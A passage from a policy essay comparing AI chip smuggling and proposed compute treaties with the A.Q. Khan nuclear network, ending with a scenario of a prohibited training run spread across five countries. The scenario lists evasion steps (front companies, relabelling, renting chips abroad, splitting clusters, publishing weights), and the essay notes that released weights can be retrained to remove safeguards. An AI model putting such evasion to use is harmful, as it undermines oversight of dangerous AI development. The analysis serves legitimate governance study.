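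In July 2026 several people told reporters that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill, which presidents rarely veto, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The chip bill had not become law by early December. By then Congress had become more interested because Huang had admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

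### The chip trade and the Khan network

Both trades deal in goods that are legal in most places. SCOPE's aluminium parts were legal in Malaysia, and anyone in Malaysia or Singapore may own an Nvidia server. But Libya had to hide its centrifuge plant from inspectors, while a Chinese company with smuggled chips can run an ordinary data centre and need only conceal how it got them.

The chip smugglers' routes partly overlap with the Khan network's in Malaysia and Singapore. Khan's associates used Malaysia for manufacturing and Singapore as a source of metal, while chip smugglers use both countries for transshipment. Most of Libya's equipment passed through Dubai, which does not appear in the chip cases described here. The chips went through Taiwan, Hong Kong and probably Canada, and Gong's workers disguised them inside the United States.

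Loose centrifuge parts were hard to identify, but an Nvidia board carries its maker's name and a serial number. Chip smugglers therefore have to put effort into the labels, and they lie mainly about who the customer is.

That lie is easier to hide because the lawful market is so large. The Lenovo division that sold to Hsu had sales of $17.7 billion in 2025, and his entire planned order was less than 1 per cent of that. According to Tenet, Libya paid at most $200 million for its whole nuclear programme, less than half the value of what the New York defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks.

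The largest difference is the number of sellers. Khan's customers depended on one source for the know-how, and nobody replaced him. Grunewald believes many chip smugglers are opportunists, such as trading companies that notice how much they can earn reselling GPUs. Any of them can buy from several server builders and resellers, so the arrest of Hsu's ring left the other routes open. But nearly all the chips in these cases came from Nvidia, which gives governments one company to regulate at the start of the chain, whereas Khan's network had no comparable single manufacturer.

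Investigators relied on informants in both the Khan network and AI chip smuggling cases. The CIA paid the Tinners, but Grunewald says whoever reported the New Jersey warehouse did it "out of the goodness of their heart".

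## Proposals to apply the precedent to AI, and how well it fits

American controls on AI chips mainly bind American companies and the people who deal with them. Several researchers want wider controls, modelled on the international system for nuclear materials. Their proposals draw on treaties and supplier agreements, some of which were already in force while Khan was selling nuclear technology. Nobody appears to have published an AI proposal based on the break-up of the Khan network or on the PSI.

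### What the proposals ask for

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that capable AI could help a small group attack computer networks or create a virus. They want governments to keep advanced chips away from such groups and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also want safeguards in the models themselves. Each chip would check its own location by signal delay, and could shut itself down if somebody moved it to an unauthorised country. They cite the NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. Their chapter on nonproliferation mentions neither Khan nor the PSI.

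*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the newest AI chips to any country that did not comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The proposal is modeled on Article III of the NPT, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that the IAEA has not found compliant.

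Belfield would build the agreement in four stages. In the first, as few as six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would report transfers to a registry in which each chip had its own number. In the second, sellers would keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would make random checks. In the third, manufacturers would add security features such as location verification. Members would withhold chips from outsiders only in the fourth stage. Belfield expects the threat of being cut off to work because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile.

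*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar bargain, in which members follow common safety rules and jointly restrict what reaches non-members. It adds that buyers have a reason to accept security features in chips, because an honest company in a country that Washington distrusts could use them to prove that it was complying with its export licence.

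Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop anyone from building it. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared sites open to inspectors.

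Chip limits would gradually lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to train AI with less computing power, so the draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries comply, such as automated reviews of companies' code and interviews with scientists. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects.

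Those methods also exposed Khan, and Scher comes closest to using his case. The paper mentions stings against people buying for weapons programmes. It also cites the Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry that discussed Khan's network among other subjects, on detecting secret programmes. But it does not name Khan or the PSI.

Khan's suppliers did much of their work by getting around the kind of rules that treaties create, which makes treaties a weaker model for AI. An AI agreement could have the same weakness as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members hardly checked sales to one another. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, chip sales between members would normally be approved, but each transfer would require 14 days' notice and inspectors could watch it. Belfield's proposed registry and random audits would offer weaker protection, because a buyer like Hsu can lie about who the customer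 is to a company that keeps perfect records.

### Centrifuge parts, chips and weights

The table compares the goods in Khan's trade with chips and weights.

| Feature | Khan's centrifuge trade | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk and visibility | About a million parts for one plant, hard to recognise singly | Labelled boards; large data centres are conspicuous | A file on a portable drive |
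| Suppliers | One source of know-how, many workshops | Very few makers, many resellers | A few developers, then anyone with a copy |
| Copying | Easy for drawings, hard for machines | Very hard | Exact and almost free |
| Agreement on contraband | Broad for centrifuges, poor for parts | Mainly American rules | Almost none |
| Insiders to recruit | Suppliers and engineers | Brokers, warehouse staff, engineers | Developers' staff, before a release |
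| States that shelter the seller | Pakistan | Countries outside the controls | Any country that permits release |

Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips emit none, which makes them harder to find at a border. But the aluminium parts on the BBC China emitted none either, so smuggled chips are no harder to find in this respect than most of Khan's cargo.

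Chips are easier to find in large clusters. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably locate one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Model weights have no comparable footprint, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte.

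The small number of chip makers is the best argument for the nuclear comparison. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Belfield adds that these companies are concentrated in five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Khan's suppliers for Libya were spread over 13 countries.

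Having few makers does not prevent diversion, however. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip smuggling relatively small, but that is hard to reconcile with the later median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled that year.

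Governments also disagree about which AI goods are dangerous. Most governments accepted that a secret centrifuge plant in Libya was a threat, even where their laws did not cover its parts. The United States changed its own position on chips when it decided to allow H200 sales to China. There is almost no precedent for controlling model weights. The closest Scher found is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, to add "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use goods.

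Informants could be valuable in stopping illicit trade in both nuclear technology and AI model weights, but for weights they have to speak up before a public release, because afterward they have nothing left to reveal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, any of whom might report a secret training run. The same people could also leak the weights, and a single leak is enough to let others copy them.

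A government that shelters the seller is a problem in every case. Belfield warns of "compute havens", which would use loose rules to attract developers as tax havens attract money, and expects the chip-producing countries to cut them off. That might work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but it would be less effective against China, which has its own chip industry. Even Pakistan, which needed American support, refused to let foreign investigators question Khan.

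Other governments may also distrust the country that enforces the controls. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, objects that tracking chips and disabling them remotely would transfer enormous power to the United States. Belfield concedes that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent losing access to chips, and that critics might say the agreement is as unfair as the NPT. A PSI-style arrangement would provoke less resistance because each government would act under its own law, but that also means no government would have to act.

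### What happens after a release

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment, likening chips to centrifuges and the trained model to enriched uranium. They also state the main objection, that nuclear proliferation has "no obvious parallels" to the release of model weights.

Information about nuclear weapons has spread, but not everyone who has it has obtained a bomb. FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network* quotes a thesis by Christopher Clary, who counted four "keys" to a nuclear weapon that had escaped state control: supplier networks, material, enrichment technology and warhead designs. Libya had the warhead documents but never got a working enrichment plant. In the comparison with AI, however, a model's published weights correspond to enriched uranium, not to warhead designs. Sastry and colleagues say that a person with moderate skill in machine learning could use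 published weights without the huge amount of computing needed for training.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that public weights have "irreversibly proliferated". The safeguards they propose also lose much of their value once weights are public, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

The objection becomes more serious as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, get closer to the best closed ones. Scher estimated in 2026 that the methods available from the open-source community were perhaps several months behind the frontier. If open-weight models are about as far behind, stopping a shipment of chips may delay a group only until it can download a model as good as the one it planned to train.

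That estimate is rough, and the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. But even if the gap is several months, a policy that relies on keeping today's capabilities secret looks weak.

### Why chips still matter

The usual reply is that training a better model, or running one for millions of users, still takes many chips. Scher and colleagues base their proposed treaty on this. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the treaty's limit, many of them with public weights. The treaty would let people keep using those models but not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, the further training that improves a finished model.

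They calculate that a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming the chips work at half their maximum speed, which is optimistic. At that rate, the cluster would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so it would be easier to break the treaty by improving an existing model than by training a new one.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. The draft treaty lets anyone own up to 16 such chips without monitoring. A cluster of that size could serve only a small number of users at once, but that might be enough for a small group planning a cyberattack.

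The reply therefore works fairly well against the danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues, a new and far more capable system, because somebody has to train such a system. But if a released model is already capable enough to help with the misuse that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the reply does much less to address that danger.

Chip limits would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years, the 16 chips could do in about 80 days what first took them two years. Banning the research would slow this decline, but Scher reports that developers found around half the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably detect every cluster of that size.

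Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint outdated, partly because high demand makes the controls hard to enforce. It compares chip smuggling with the spyware trade, where intermediaries play a similar part. Even a temporary chokepoint, however, could give governments time to prepare.

### A prohibited model in five countries

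Suppose that governments have banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a group plans a run ten times that limit. Its front company in one country buys 2,400 H100s, the same number as in Hsu's second order. A freight agent in a second country relabels them and ships them to a data centre in a third. Programmers in a fourth country run the training remotely, and a colleague in a fifth publishes the weights. The training would take about seven weeks under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

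A PSI-style arrangement could help when a front company tries to buy chips, if a partner government knew about the company. That government could warn the seller's government, which could refuse an export licence, as a European government did in 2005 over coolers for Iran. But if the front company says it will use the chips domestically, as Hsu did in his first order, no licence is needed and the warning would have to reach the seller.

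The best opportunity to intercept the chips is while they are in transit. Customs officers could open the boxes in port and detain the chips if they were falsely declared, and governments along the route could refuse permission for a cargo flight. They would need to know which shipment to stop. Allison and Herzog note that the exposure of Khan's network led to new ways of combining trade and shipping data. These methods might help identify an unlikely buyer. The countries involved would also have to treat the chips as contraband or find another offence that allowed them to act.

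A seizure would cost the group money and perhaps delay it by months. The group could then order again from another reseller, or rent chips already in a data centre abroad, which would leave no shipment to stop.

Once the chips are running, the PSI's methods no longer apply, because they deal with goods in transit. The host government could raid the data centre under its own law if it knew the site existed. Scher and colleagues think larger sites could probably be detected and are unsure about smaller ones; this site, with 2,400 chips, falls between the two. Their proposed treaty would require the host to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the United States and China had both agreed to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries request short-notice inspections, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

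Seven weeks is also very little time for detection, since investigators in the Hsu case took three months to get from a detained shipment to the warehouses. The group could make detection even harder by placing 480 chips in each of the five countries, though training across distant sites is more difficult. The draft treaty would ban research into methods for training across distant sites because they could help groups avoid detection.

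Interdiction cannot stop the programmers from sending their instructions, because no cargo crosses a border. Police in the programmers' country could stop them if the work were a crime there. The draft treaty forbids members to fund, host, supervise or procure for prohibited research, which makes each government responsible for the part on its own territory. Scher and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a company in one country has an employee in another who operates chips in a third. The treaty's prohibition would close a gap that Khan's suppliers exploited, though the owner of the data centre could still claim, like the managers of SCOPE, not to have known what the customer was doing.

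Nobody could interdict the publication either. Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, about as long as Panama has to answer an American request to board a ship. If the host government arrived the next day, it could seize the chips but could not recover the copies already sent.

Governments would have more chances to stop the group by infiltrating it than by watching its cargo. An intelligence service could recruit one of the programmers or pose as the chip reseller, as the CIA posed as a supplier of centrifuge equipment. Scher suggests stings to catch chip owners willing to rent to secret projects. But the service would have to act before the group finished training its model, because it could not retrieve a model that strangers had already downloaded. In Khan's case, the CIA let deliveries continue for years while it mapped the network, and the United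 States could still remove Libya's centrifuges afterwards.
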